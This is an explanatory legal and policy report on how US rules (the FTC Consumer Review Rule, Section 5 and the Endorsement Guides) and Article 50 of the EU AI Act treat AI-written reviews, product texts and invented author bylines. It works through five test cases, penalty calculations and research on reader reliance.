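# Disclosure rules for AI-written commercial text and invented bylines

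## AI-written text, invented authors and what a disclosure rule can require

Companies, publishers and individuals use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write customer reviews, buying guides, product descriptions, web articles, books and other text that they sell or use to sell something else. Some publish this text under the names of authors or customers who do not exist. Lawmakers and online shops have responded with disclosure rules, which differ in the texts they cover, the facts publishers must reveal and who sees the disclosure.

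Most of them also depend on how much of the work AI did. The *Content Guidelines* for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, have a usable definition. Text is AI-generated if an AI tool created the wording, even if a person edited it heavily afterwards. It is AI-assisted if a person wrote it and used AI to brainstorm, correct or polish. Readers can seldom tell the difference from the text. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes AI-generated text as often indistinguishable from human writing, especially when a writer blends it into a longer piece. It also notes that writers tend not to disclose AI use, although readers expect them to.

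An invented byline is an author's name, often with a biography and a portrait, that presents a person who does not exist as the writer. Language models make such people easy to invent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave many versions of the leading models 30 prompts each for biographies of fictional experts, without specifying a name. One 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude named the expert "Elena Vasquez" about two thirds of the time, and a version of Google's Gemini used "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time. These answers were not deceptive, because the prompts asked for fiction, but the researchers then found Vasquez presented on the web as a volcano expert, a member of a clinic's staff and a satisfied customer. The two newest Claude versions in the study gave her name in only 6% and 10% of answers, which limits its use as a sign that a model invented the person.

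### Three facts a reader may be missing

A reader of a commercial text may not know that AI wrote it, that the named author does not exist, or that nobody had the experience described. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

Suppose a hiker walks 200 kilometres in new boots, gives a chatbot a page of notes and posts the review it writes under her own name. AI wrote the words, but the hiker and the walk are real. In a second case, a journalist tests six kettles and writes up the results without AI, but the magazine prints the article under a made-up name. Only the author is fictitious. In a third, a restaurant owner's cousin writes a five-star review himself and signs his real name. He hides only the fact that he has never eaten there, and people wrote reviews like this long before AI.

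Outsiders often cannot tell which of these facts a publisher has hidden. When the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* had to explain product reviews credited to people who did not exist, it said its supplier had let writers use pen names "to protect author privacy". Santa Clara University's *Authenticity in the AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap* treats the same articles as AI content. The names were false in either case, and readers could not tell from the page whether people had written the reviews, as the supplier said, or AI had.

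### Ghostwriters, pen names and invented experts

Invented bylines, which publishers sometimes defend as a new form of an old custom, resemble ghostwriting in that the named author did not write the text. The main difference is that a ghostwriter's client is a real person. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate was over 100 years old?*, defines ghostwriting as a paid arrangement in which one person writes under another's name, and traces the term to a Nebraska newspaper of 1908. Both sides consent, the client takes ownership of the text, and the acknowledgments often thank the ghostwriter indirectly. When Kristi Noem's memoir wrongly indicated that she had met Kim Jong Un, she blamed her ghostwriter, but reporters could still question her about it.

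A pen name hides a real writer's identity, but her account of what she did and saw can still be true. An invented expert also has an invented history, such as a degree, twenty years in the trade or a month spent testing mattresses, and readers give weight to the advice because of that history. Some cases fall in between. A real publisher working with AI was behind Jianwei Xun, a supposed philosopher from Hong Kong, according to ISPR's *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, but the publisher also made up a biography for Xun. A borrowed byline uses the name of a real person who neither wrote nor approved the text.

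AI authorship can offend people even when the sender is real and the notice is honest. Anderson recounts an email that Vanderbilt University sent its students in February 2023, after a fatal shooting at another campus. The university disclosed in tiny type that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students objected at once, and the university apologised and opened an investigation.

Noti-Victor (2025), in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, points out that the law has never required producers to reveal how they made a creative work, and that nobody can sue over an undisclosed ghostwriter. He argues that AI is different because many people prefer human-made works and because readers turn to art partly to meet another self. Producers also have a financial motive to hide their use of AI, since US copyright protects only human authorship. His argument concerns art and entertainment, and it is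 hard to extend to product descriptions, which few people read to meet another self.

### Two designs for a rule

A ban on misrepresentation prohibits false statements and false implications, whatever tool produced them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, set out its general version in a policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983). Under that statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. An opinion can break the ban if it misrepresents the qualifications of the person who holds it, which would apply to an invented expert. The ban is harder to apply to silence, because the FTC does not consider all omissions deceptive, even where the information would benefit consumers.

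The U.S. Supreme Court drew the same line more sharply in a securities case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie's subsidiary stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%, but the company's public offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap of 0.5%. An investor sued after the share price fell 41%. The Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud provision at issue covers lies and half-truths but not "pure omissions", where a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. The ruling does not bind the FTC, which works under a different statute, but its categories also apply to commercial text. "Reviewed by Dr Lena Hart, nutritionist" is a lie if there is no Dr Hart. "Our editors chose these ten blenders" is a half-truth if the editors picked them from a chatbot's list without handling any of them.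 An unsigned product description that does not mention AI is, on its face, a pure omission.

The FTC judges a text by its overall impression and can sometimes presume that an omission will create a false belief. Noti-Victor therefore counts FTC action against deceptive omissions among the possible remedies for hidden AI authorship. The agency would still have to show that the omission was material.

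By contrast, a publisher breaks a duty to disclose by saying nothing about AI, even if every sentence in the text is true. KDP's rule is a private example of such a duty, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act is a public one. Article 50 requires labels on some AI-generated text and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An authority can enforce a duty to disclose without proving that anyone was likely to be misled, but the rule needs a workable definition of AI-generated text and can burden honest publishers.

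An "AI-generated" label also discloses only how the text was produced. Readers who see it under a rave review by an invented customer still have no reason to doubt that the customer exists. The FTC's 1983 statement warns that fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not correct an otherwise deceptive message. A ban such as the Consumer Review Rule, the FTC's 2024 rule against fake reviews, prohibits the invented customer directly and does not stop the hiker from using a chatbot.

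### Who receives the disclosure

Legislators use "disclosure" to mean more than a notice to readers. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, seven of them enacted, and found that legislators use the term for both visible and invisible signals. One California law separates "manifest" disclosures, which people easily perceive, from "latent" ones, which are present but hidden.

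A label is a visible notice that tells readers AI generated or altered the text. A rule can instead require disclosure to a platform. Amazon's KDP requires publishers to "inform us" of AI-generated content, and shoppers see that disclosure only if Amazon passes it on.

The third possible recipient is detection software, which reads machine-readable marking. One form is metadata, a record of origin that travels with a file but is lost when someone copies only the text. Another is a watermark, a pattern that the AI system works into its output and that an algorithm can find. Google has built one that covers text. OpenAI developed one for ChatGPT but decided against using it. According to Fábrega and colleagues, OpenAI said it worried about false alarms, stigma for non-native speakers who use the tool legitimately, and easy removal. In a survey, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT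 if it watermarked its output. Where no marking exists, a classifier can guess from the text alone whether AI wrote it, but classifiers raise many false alarms and writers can evade them.

A person reading on a phone can't see a signal meant for software. The European Commission (2026) therefore expects deployers, the businesses and professionals who use an AI system under their own authority, to label text so that people can perceive the label without technical tools.

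### Reliance, and why a trust rating does not measure it

Disclosure rules presumably tell readers about AI so that they can act on the information. Reliance is what readers do or believe because of a text, such as buying the supplement, following the advice, sharing the article or changing their minds. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate an author or a text on a scale.

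Reliance calls for other instruments. One that *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes is the weight of advice, which records how far people move from their own first estimate towards the advice they receive:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a reader guesses that a blender is worth $60, then settles on $80 after reading a guide that puts it at $100, the weight of advice is 0.5 because the reader moved halfway to the guide's figure. A reader who makes the same change but calls the guide untrustworthy has relied on it just as much.

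In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI answers shallow and error-prone but still used them heavily, partly because asking a machine was socially easier than asking an expert. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. That standard is hard for a disclosure label to meet, because a label that made readers discount good and bad text equally would reduce reliance without improving it.

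Much research on AI disclosure measures only attitudes. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to rate a text's author before and after telling them how much of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell after disclosure, most for social and personal writing. Participants did not have to buy, share or decide anything, so regulators cannot learn from the experiment whether disclosure changes what people do.

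Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured how an AI label affected both readers' ratings of a story and what they would give up to finish it. They gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. Half believed that an acclaimed author had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. Partway through the story, the researchers asked how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing work, each person would give up to read the ending. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, but it did not significantly reduce the money or typing time people offered, or the time they spent reading. The average money offer differed by only 0.2 cents, well within chance. Even the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same under either label. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to what people would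 give up, though the stakes were tiny and readers of fiction may behave differently from shoppers looking for health advice.

The gap also matters legally because the FTC's materiality test depends on what consumers choose and do. The agency can consider a survey in which people say they dislike AI-generated text, but that is weaker evidence than a change in what they buy.

### Five test texts

Five short cases make it possible to compare rules that use different vocabularies.

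| Text | Did AI write the words? | Is the named author invented? | Is the experience invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A five-star supplement review, signed by a customer who does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. A magazine buying guide under an invented expert with an AI-generated portrait | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone else tested the products |
| C. An AI-written book on climate change that nobody reviewed, self-published in an online shop | Yes | Not necessarily | The book need not claim any |
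| D. An AI-drafted product description with no health, safety or sustainability claim | Yes | No author named | None claimed |
| E. A real customer's honest review, polished with AI | No, AI only assisted | No | No |

Text A is the easy case for a ban on misrepresentation. Text B is harder, because the false statement is in the biography and every sentence about the products may be true. Text C may contain no lie about its author. Its danger is unchecked errors on a subject of public importance, which a ban on false claims about authorship will not catch. Texts D and E show how a rule could go too far. Requiring a label on D would add a notice to a page that may have misled no one. Treating E like A would penalise a customer who bought and used the product, gave an honest opinion and wanted help with the spelling.

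## The US rule on fake reviews and testimonials

The Consumer Review Rule has applied since 21 October 2024. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC (2024) acknowledged that the prohibited practices were already illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency wanted a rule largely because its remedies under Section 5 are slow and weak. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to win money back for consumers. It instead had to bring an administrative case, wait for any appeal to finish, and then file a lawsuit in which it had to prove fraudulent or dishonest conduct. When a business breaks the rule, the FTC can go straight to court for compensation and civil penalties.

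The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the rule. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC cited reporting on AI tools as part of its evidence that fake reviews are common. It added in a footnote that these tools produce large numbers of realistic fake reviews quickly and cheaply. The footnote also says that the rule covers AI-generated reviews and that the FTC hopes it will deter this use of AI. The law firm Mintz (2024) also concludes that the rule's general requirements apply to AI-generated reviews, although none are specific to AI.

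### Businesses, reviews and testimonials

Section 465.2, the central provision, applies to businesses, defined as any individual, partnership, corporation or other commercial entity that sells products or services. The definition covers advertising agencies, brokers of fake reviews and freelancers who write reviews for money. It also appears to cover a self-published author who sells her own books, so she would break the rule by having a chatbot write reviews of her books from invented readers. Ordinary customers are not liable for what they write in a review, according to answers for businesses that FTC staff issued in November 2024. The answers are not law, as the firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) points out, but they show how the staff interpret the rule.

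A consumer review is an evaluation that a consumer, or a "purported" consumer, submits to a website or platform with a space for them, such as the review section of a retailer's product page. A star rating counts even without text. One review platform asked the FTC to drop "purported", arguing that it fed a false belief that reviews are unreliable. The agency kept the word because some reviews are fake. Without it, a company might have argued that an invented customer is not a consumer and so cannot have written a consumer review.

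A comment on Reddit is not a consumer review, because people do not submit it to a space set aside for reviews, and a blogger's article is not one either. Either can be a testimonial if an advertiser pays for it. A consumer testimonial is an advertising or promotional message that people are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs or experiences of someone who has used the product. A celebrity testimonial is the same kind of message from a well-known person. Since the test is what people are likely to believe, an invented speaker can give a testimonial. A company that copies a customer's review into an advertisement turns the review into a testimonial and takes on more responsibility for it.

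### The three forbidden misrepresentations

A review or testimonial is fake or false under section 465.2 if it materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether she used or otherwise had experience with the product, or what her experience was. The misrepresentation can be express or implied.

The FTC's draft rule would have banned any review by someone who "does not exist". Two trade associations objected that this would outlaw satire. The agency accepted that the draft could prohibit speech that deceives nobody, and gave the example of virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters that advertise products on social media. The final rule prohibits only material misrepresentations, so an invented person in an advertisement is lawful if the audience understands that she is invented. FTC staff apply the same reasoning to AI-generated "stock avatars", such as those that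 TikTok offers advertisers. The rule does not ban these avatars outright, but it prohibits using one to deliver a fake or false testimonial.

FTC staff say the rule also prohibits a company from having an avatar of a celebrity praise a product without the celebrity's permission if reasonable consumers would think the endorsement was real. The investor Mark Cuban told the FTC during the rulemaking that more than 100 people had emailed him after buying fake products promoted with images of him or his fellow judges on the TV show *Shark Tank*.

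A reviewer must have used the product but need not have bought it. For example, someone who ate a restaurant's food at a friend's house has some experience of the restaurant, but she may not overstate that experience.

The FTC distinguishes a reviewer's experience, meaning what happened when she used the product, from her opinion of it. FTC staff say that a reviewer who claims to like a product she dislikes does not make the review false under section 465.2. This distinction matters when people use AI to edit a review. If a hiker writes "good boots" in her notes and a chatbot changes this to "superb boots", it has exaggerated her opinion. If it adds that she had no blisters after 200 kilometres, and she wrote nothing about blisters, it has invented an experience. She is still not liable as an ordinary customer, but a boot company that paid for the review or used it in an advertisement could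 be.

### What a business has to know

The rule sets different knowledge standards for different conduct.

| What the business does | Knowledge needed to break section 465.2 |
|---|---|
| Writes, creates or sells a fake or false review or testimonial | None stated |
| Buys a review of itself or of a product it sells | It knew or should have known that the review was fake or false |
| Publishes a testimonial about itself or a product it sells | It knew or should have known that the testimonial was fake or false |
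| Obtains a review for another site from its own staff, agents or their immediate relatives | It knew or should have known that the review was fake or false |
| Merely hosts reviews that customers submit | Exempt |

The first row matters most for AI-generated text. A company that uses software to produce testimonials from invented customers cannot escape liability by showing that no employee read them. It probably also cannot argue that the software, rather than the company, created them. During the rulemaking, a commenter suggested that a business could evade the ban by dictating a fake review to someone else. The FTC replied that a business that pays someone to transcribe a fake review is creating it. Prompting a chatbot to write a fake review is hard to distinguish from paying someone to transcribe one.

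Commenters on the draft disagreed about the "should have known" standard for buying and publishing. Several companies and trade associations wanted liability only for actual knowledge. Amazon suggested "knew or consciously avoided" knowing, while Consumer Reports wanted no knowledge requirement, because Section 5 has none. The FTC kept its standard. It thought a company should not be liable for a testimonial it had no reason to doubt.

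A business that buys reviews has no general duty to investigate each one, but it may become liable if it ignores clear warning signs. The FTC's examples include reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, arrive in large numbers within a short period, or describe the wrong product. A company that detects fake reviews suggested adding vague content and unnatural language, and the FTC agreed that these may count. Modern language models write so fluently that unnatural language is a poor clue, but timing and factual mistakes are still useful.

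Two exemptions narrow the standard further. A business may email all its customers to ask for reviews without becoming responsible for the false ones it receives. A retailer that only hosts reviews need not screen them, even if it invites customers to submit them and calculates average ratings. Consumer groups wanted the rule to impose duties on review platforms, but the FTC considered this beyond the scope of the rulemaking. An online shop can therefore display AI-generated fake reviews without breaking section 465.2, provided that it did not write them, buy them or obtain them from insiders.

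### Insiders and company-controlled review sites

Section 465.5 contains the rule's only duty to disclose. An officer or manager who reviews her own company's product must disclose her relationship to it. A company that publishes a testimonial by an employee or agent must make sure the testimonial discloses the connection, unless the audience can already tell or the company had no reason to know about the connection. Officers and managers who ask employees or immediate relatives for reviews must tell them to disclose the relationship. If they learn that such a review appeared without the disclosure, they must ask the reviewer either to add it or to delete the review.

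Immediate relatives are spouses, parents, children and siblings, so the restaurant owner's cousin who praised a meal he never ate is not one. If the owner knowingly gave him money or even a free dinner for the review, the owner bought a false review and broke section 465.2. If the owner only asked him for it, the rule probably does not cover the review, and the FTC would have to rely on Section 5.

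The insider's disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", meaning difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online it must also be unavoidable, so a disclosure fails if readers have to click a link or hover over an icon to see it. Some advertisers objected that older staff guidance had accepted certain disclosures behind links, but the FTC answered that a disclosure does not work if people don't see it. A disclosure in the first line of a written review is good enough, and it can be as short as "my company's" or "my wife's company's".

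The FTC states that this definition matters only for section 465.5. A manager who has a chatbot write her review can comply by beginning with "I use my company's blender every day", if she does. Labeling the review "written with AI" would not be enough, because readers would still not know that she works for the manufacturer. The rule does not require her or anyone else to disclose AI use.

Labeling a fake review as AI-written would not make it legal. The FTC considered a similar question when it wrote section 465.4, which prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they be positive or negative. Some commenters thought such payments should be legal if the reviewer disclosed them. The agency refused, reasoning that no disclosure can cure a false review and that many shoppers look only at the average star rating. Those shoppers would not see a label on an individual review.

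Section 465.6 prohibits a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about a category that includes its own products. A mattress company breaks this rule if it secretly runs a "Sleep Institute" that ranks mattresses and puts its own first. So does a company that invents a quality seal, presents it as independent and awards it to itself. The provision excludes consumer reviews, so retailers can still host them on their own sites.

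The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a staff template for companies suspected of violations, presents section 465.6 as requiring a site that ranks products to disclose clearly and conspicuously that a seller of those products controls it. The rule's text contains no such requirement. The two positions are compatible if the disclosure is a way to avoid implying independence, as the FTC described it in 2024. The agency also said then that a disclosure could not correct a false express claim of independence. The disclosure concerns who controls the site, not the use of AI.

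### What Section 5 and the Endorsement Guides add

Section 5 covers all deceptive commercial claims, including those outside the rule's definitions of a review and a testimonial. The FTC does not have to prove that the business knew its claim was false. If a chatbot writes that a pan is safe in a 250-degree oven and the handle melts at 180, the seller has made a false claim, even though software wrote it.

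The Endorsement Guides set out how the FTC interprets Section 5 when an advertiser uses somebody else's opinion to sell a product. They are guidance, so the agency must still prove a violation of Section 5 itself. They cover more than the rule does, including paid influencers and endorsements by organisations and experts.

The Guides' passage on experts matters most for invented bylines. If an advertisement presents an endorser as an expert, she must have the qualifications it implies. She must also have used that expertise to evaluate the product, about as thoroughly as people in her field would normally consider necessary. An invented dermatologist meets neither requirement, and a real one who signs a chatbot's article about face creams without examining any of them doesn't meet the second. The Guides do not prohibit her from using a chatbot to write up an evaluation she carried out.

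Under the Guides, an advertiser may also use a picture of someone other than the endorser, unless the picture misrepresents an important attribute of the endorser. A supplement company could break Section 5 by illustrating a real customer's comments on weight loss with an AI-generated portrait of a much slimmer woman. The FTC deliberately left this kind of deception out of section 465.2. The Guides also call for endorsers' connections with the advertiser to be disclosed when readers would not expect them, such as a free product in return for a review.

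None of this creates a general duty to disclose AI authorship, because the FTC must still show that failing to disclose it was deceptive. The FTC would have a good case against a company that sells "personal diet plans written by our nutritionists" and has a chatbot write them. It would have a much weaker case against a seller that used a chatbot to write an ordinary product description.

### How the penalties work

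A business can break the rule without owing a civil penalty. To obtain one, the FTC must prove that the business knew its conduct was unfair or deceptive and knew the rule prohibited it. The FTC can prove actual knowledge or knowledge that a court can fairly infer from objective circumstances. This standard is stricter than "should have known". The agency can seek compensation for injured consumers without proving this knowledge. Consumers and competitors cannot sue under the rule.

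The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's warning letter and the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The 2025 maximums apply to penalties assessed after 17 January 2025, even for earlier violations, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The government normally raises the maximums each year with inflation. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), explains that this did not happen in 2026 because a lapse in federal funding left the government without the October 2025 inflation figure. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that OMB told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

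If a court treats each fake review as one violation, the ceiling for 1,000 reviews is

1,000 × $53,088 = $53,088,000.

The actual penalty could be far smaller. The FTC lets the courts decide how to count violations. If a court treated a single order for 1,000 reviews as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $53,088. Courts must also consider factors such as the business's culpability, its history of similar conduct and its ability to pay.

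### The five test texts

Text A, the supplement review by an invented customer, is illegal under section 465.2. It misrepresents the customer's existence, her use of the supplement and her experience with it. A seller that generated the review is liable without further proof that it knew the review was fake. A seller that bought the review is liable if it knew or should have known the review was fake. The shop that only hosts the review is exempt.

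Text E, the real customer's review polished with AI, is lawful. If the seller gave her a discount for writing it, the Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of the discount but not of the chatbot.

Text D, the unsigned product description, is advertising, but it is neither a review nor a testimonial because it contains no consumer's opinion or experience. Section 5 requires its claims about the product to be true. The seller does not have to say that AI drafted them.

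Text C, the unreviewed book on climate change, is also outside the rule, because a book is not a review of a product. The rule would apply if the publisher bought or invented reader reviews to promote the book. Section 5 could apply to false claims on the sales page, such as saying the author holds a doctorate when they do not. Neither law requires anyone to check the book's contents before publication or to tell buyers that nobody did.

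Text B, the magazine buying guide by an invented expert, is the hardest to judge. It is not a consumer review, because nobody submitted it to a space for customers' evaluations. It might be a consumer testimonial, because the FTC describes a consumer as anyone who "purchased, used, or otherwise had experience with" a product, and the expert supposedly tested ten blenders. To be a testimonial, the guide would also have to be an advertising or promotional message, which is easier to argue if the magazine earns a commission on each blender readers buy.

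In its own explanation, however, the FTC states that sections 465.2 and 465.5 do not apply to "reviews, seals, or other opinions by purportedly independent experts". The agency said this to explain why it needed section 465.6, but that section covers Text B only if the magazine sells blenders or belongs to a company that does. The FTC uses "independent" to mean only that the opinion does not come from a business offering the products under review, so a magazine that doesn't sell blenders can meet that definition even if its expert is invented.

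An ordinary magazine therefore probably does not break the rule by publishing Text B, although a court could give more weight to the broad definition of a testimonial. Section 5 is the stronger basis for a case. The Endorsement Guides treat both the invented qualifications and the invented tests as deceptive in advertising. A magazine that earns nothing from the products could answer that its guide is journalism, not advertising.

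A business that invents a customer can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 under the rule, whereas a first violation of Section 5 alone normally carries no civil penalty. An exception applies to companies that received a formal notice about deceptive endorsements, which the FTC sent to hundreds of businesses in 2021. The notice lists falsely claiming a third party's endorsement as a prohibited practice, and the agency can seek civil penalties from recipients that later do so. A publisher that received the notice would therefore risk much more by inventing an expert than one that did not.

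## The EU duty to label AI-generated text

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In the United States, publishers can usually leave their use of AI undisclosed.

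The scope of the duty depends on how authorities read a few broad phrases, which the European Commission interprets in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before Article 50 took effect, but said they would apply only from their formal adoption, once all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). By 5 November it described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

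### Who owes the label

Deployers must apply the label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as a student who has a chatbot write her homework, are not deployers. The European Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so a self-published author who sells AI-written books is a deployer. If journalists or freelancers use AI on behalf of a media company and under its control, the company is the deployer.

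A company that commissions an advertisement but leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, a magazine that buys finished product guides without any say in the supplier's use of AI may not be one either. The duty would then fall on the supplier, whose name readers may never see. Online shops that only carry other people's texts are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels, but the Act does not require this.

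Publishers outside the EU have to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will use the AI's output. An American company that posts AI-generated articles on a website available worldwide may therefore have to label them. Text published before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but a publisher who generated an article that July and posted it in September must label it.

### Published, informative and of public interest

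A text is published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. A paywall makes no difference. Letters to a client, pages on a company's internal network and messages in a small private group do not count as published.

The text must also aim to inform the public, which the Commission takes to mean communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Because opinions count, a critic's review can meet this test, as can a news report. Very short texts with no real content do not meet it. The Commission also places AI-generated fantasy novels outside the Article 50 labelling duty.

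The third test, public interest, excludes far more commercial text. A matter is of public interest if it is relevant to society at large and merits public debate or scrutiny. The Commission lists politics, public services, justice, fundamental rights, security, public health, the environment and consumer safety, and adds any economic, financial, scientific or cultural development that people may debate. The matter can be local, as in the Commission's example of an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Other examples are a weather service's storm warning, investor information in a listed company's reports, and a lifestyle website's comparison of how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women.

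The Commission's example of a diet article is relevant because health advice is a common subject on commercial websites. The duty can cover such an article even if it has no political content and AI manipulated only parts of it, as in the example.

The most useful example for sellers is that advertisements and product descriptions fall outside the duty if they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A kettle description that gives only the capacity and colour needs no label. If the seller adds that the plastic is safe for preparing baby formula, the example no longer covers the description, and an authority could treat the text as informing the public about consumer safety.

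Buying guides are harder to classify, and the Commission gives no example of one. A guide to children's car seats clearly concerns consumer safety. A ranking of blenders by how smoothly they blend is hard to present as a subject of public debate, although the Commission's list of topics is long enough that someone could argue otherwise.

### The editorial exception

A text that passes all three tests still needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

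The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with knowledge of the subject and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and actually uses it. It also includes checking that facts are correct and sources are trustworthy.

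An editor who only corrects the spelling or approves the text after a glance has not reviewed it. A written editorial policy is not enough by itself. Automated review does not count, so a publisher does not qualify by having a second AI system check the text and a person correct the grammar.

The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change to the text after a proper review. If an editor approves an article and someone then has a chatbot rewrite the introduction or add a paragraph, the publisher must again treat the article as AI-generated or manipulated text, and either label it or have a person review the new version.

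Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or function to be public and easy to find, and accepts them in a website's terms and conditions or a printed book's colophon. The responsible party therefore does not have to be the author or be named near the byline. A company could print an invented name above an article, identify itself in its terms and conditions, and still meet this condition.

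Readers cannot treat a missing label as evidence of human authorship, because a chatbot may have written the whole article before an editor checked it. Amazon's KDP, by contrast, treats text written by AI as AI-generated even if it is heavily edited afterwards.

### How many publishers the exception frees

Read loosely, the exception would free most commercial publishers from the labelling duty. A publishing company is normally legally responsible for what it publishes, and any company can say that an editor looked at the article. The strict reading in the guidelines closes much of this loophole because it requires knowledge of the subject and a check of the facts, both of which take time.

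If a competent person needs 20 minutes to check an article, a website that publishes 200 AI-generated health articles a day needs almost 67 hours of review daily, or more than eight full-time reviewers. A publisher that uses AI to avoid paying for this work will probably skip the review and so have to label every article. A newspaper that already has editors and fact-checkers can use the exception for reviewed text at little extra cost.

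A breach may be hard to prove. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the voluntary code that accompanies Article 50, asks companies that rely on the exception to have a policy on review. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the company's procedures and staff for review. It need not include a record of each review. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures instead. An authority that suspects nobody checked a particular article may therefore find no document that confirms or refutes this. The volume of publication, or errors that any competent reviewer would have caught, could be better evidence.

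A court could also interpret the Act more generously than the Commission does. The Act refers only to "a process of human review or editorial control" and does not mention fact-checking or the reviewer's expertise.

The objection is therefore partly right. The exception covers publishers that do real editorial work, as legislators intended, and may in practice also cover some that only pretend to. But it explains little of the unlabelled text in online shops, because novels, ordinary product descriptions and many buying guides fail the public-interest test and so need no label even without the exception.

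### Invented authors and their portraits

Article 50 does not regulate bylines or require a named author to exist. A publisher that labels an article as AI-generated complies with the text duty even if it leaves the invented byline "by Dr Lena Hart" above it. If the exception applies, the publisher does not need the label.

Article 50 has a separate duty for deep fakes, which can apply to the portrait that often accompanies an invented author. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-altered picture, recording or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. A written name or biography therefore cannot be a deep fake.

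An invented face can count as a deep fake, because the European Commission interprets "existing" persons broadly. In the Commission's view, the image need only resemble someone who exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. That includes realistic AI-generated human "personas" but excludes things such as dragons and people who fly unaided. An image can be a deep fake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone.

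An AI-generated portrait of an invented author probably needs a label, although the Commission does not say so. Readers would take a realistic headshot beside a biography for a photograph of the article's author. The lighter rules for evidently artistic or fictional works are unlikely to apply. The Commission does not apply them to a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product, because the video only shows what the product can do. A portrait that makes a buying guide look more reliable has a similarly practical purpose.

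The editorial exception covers text but not deep fakes. By this argument, a magazine whose editors fact-checked an AI-generated guide could leave the text unlabeled but would still have to label the AI-generated photo of its invented author.

The argument also has weak points. None of the Commission's examples involves an author's portrait, and a court could hold that "existing persons" covers only real people, which would exclude invented authors. A publisher could avoid the issue by using a drawing, a stock photograph of a real model or no picture. The duty also does not apply to deep fakes that publishers generated before 2 August 2026, so many older portraits may stay unlabelled.

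Even a portrait labelled "AI generated" would not show whether Dr Hart exists, because some real authors use AI-generated headshots. The label might still lead a suspicious reader to search for her name, while a label on the article alone would give less reason to do so.

### Where and when the label must appear

Readers must receive the information clearly and distinguishably, no later than their first exposure to the text. This applies to each reader separately, so a notice shown only on the day of publication does not cover someone who first sees the text a month later. The European Commission rejects notices that people can easily miss, such as those in terms of use or under several layers of menus. However, the terms of use are an acceptable place to name the party with editorial responsibility.

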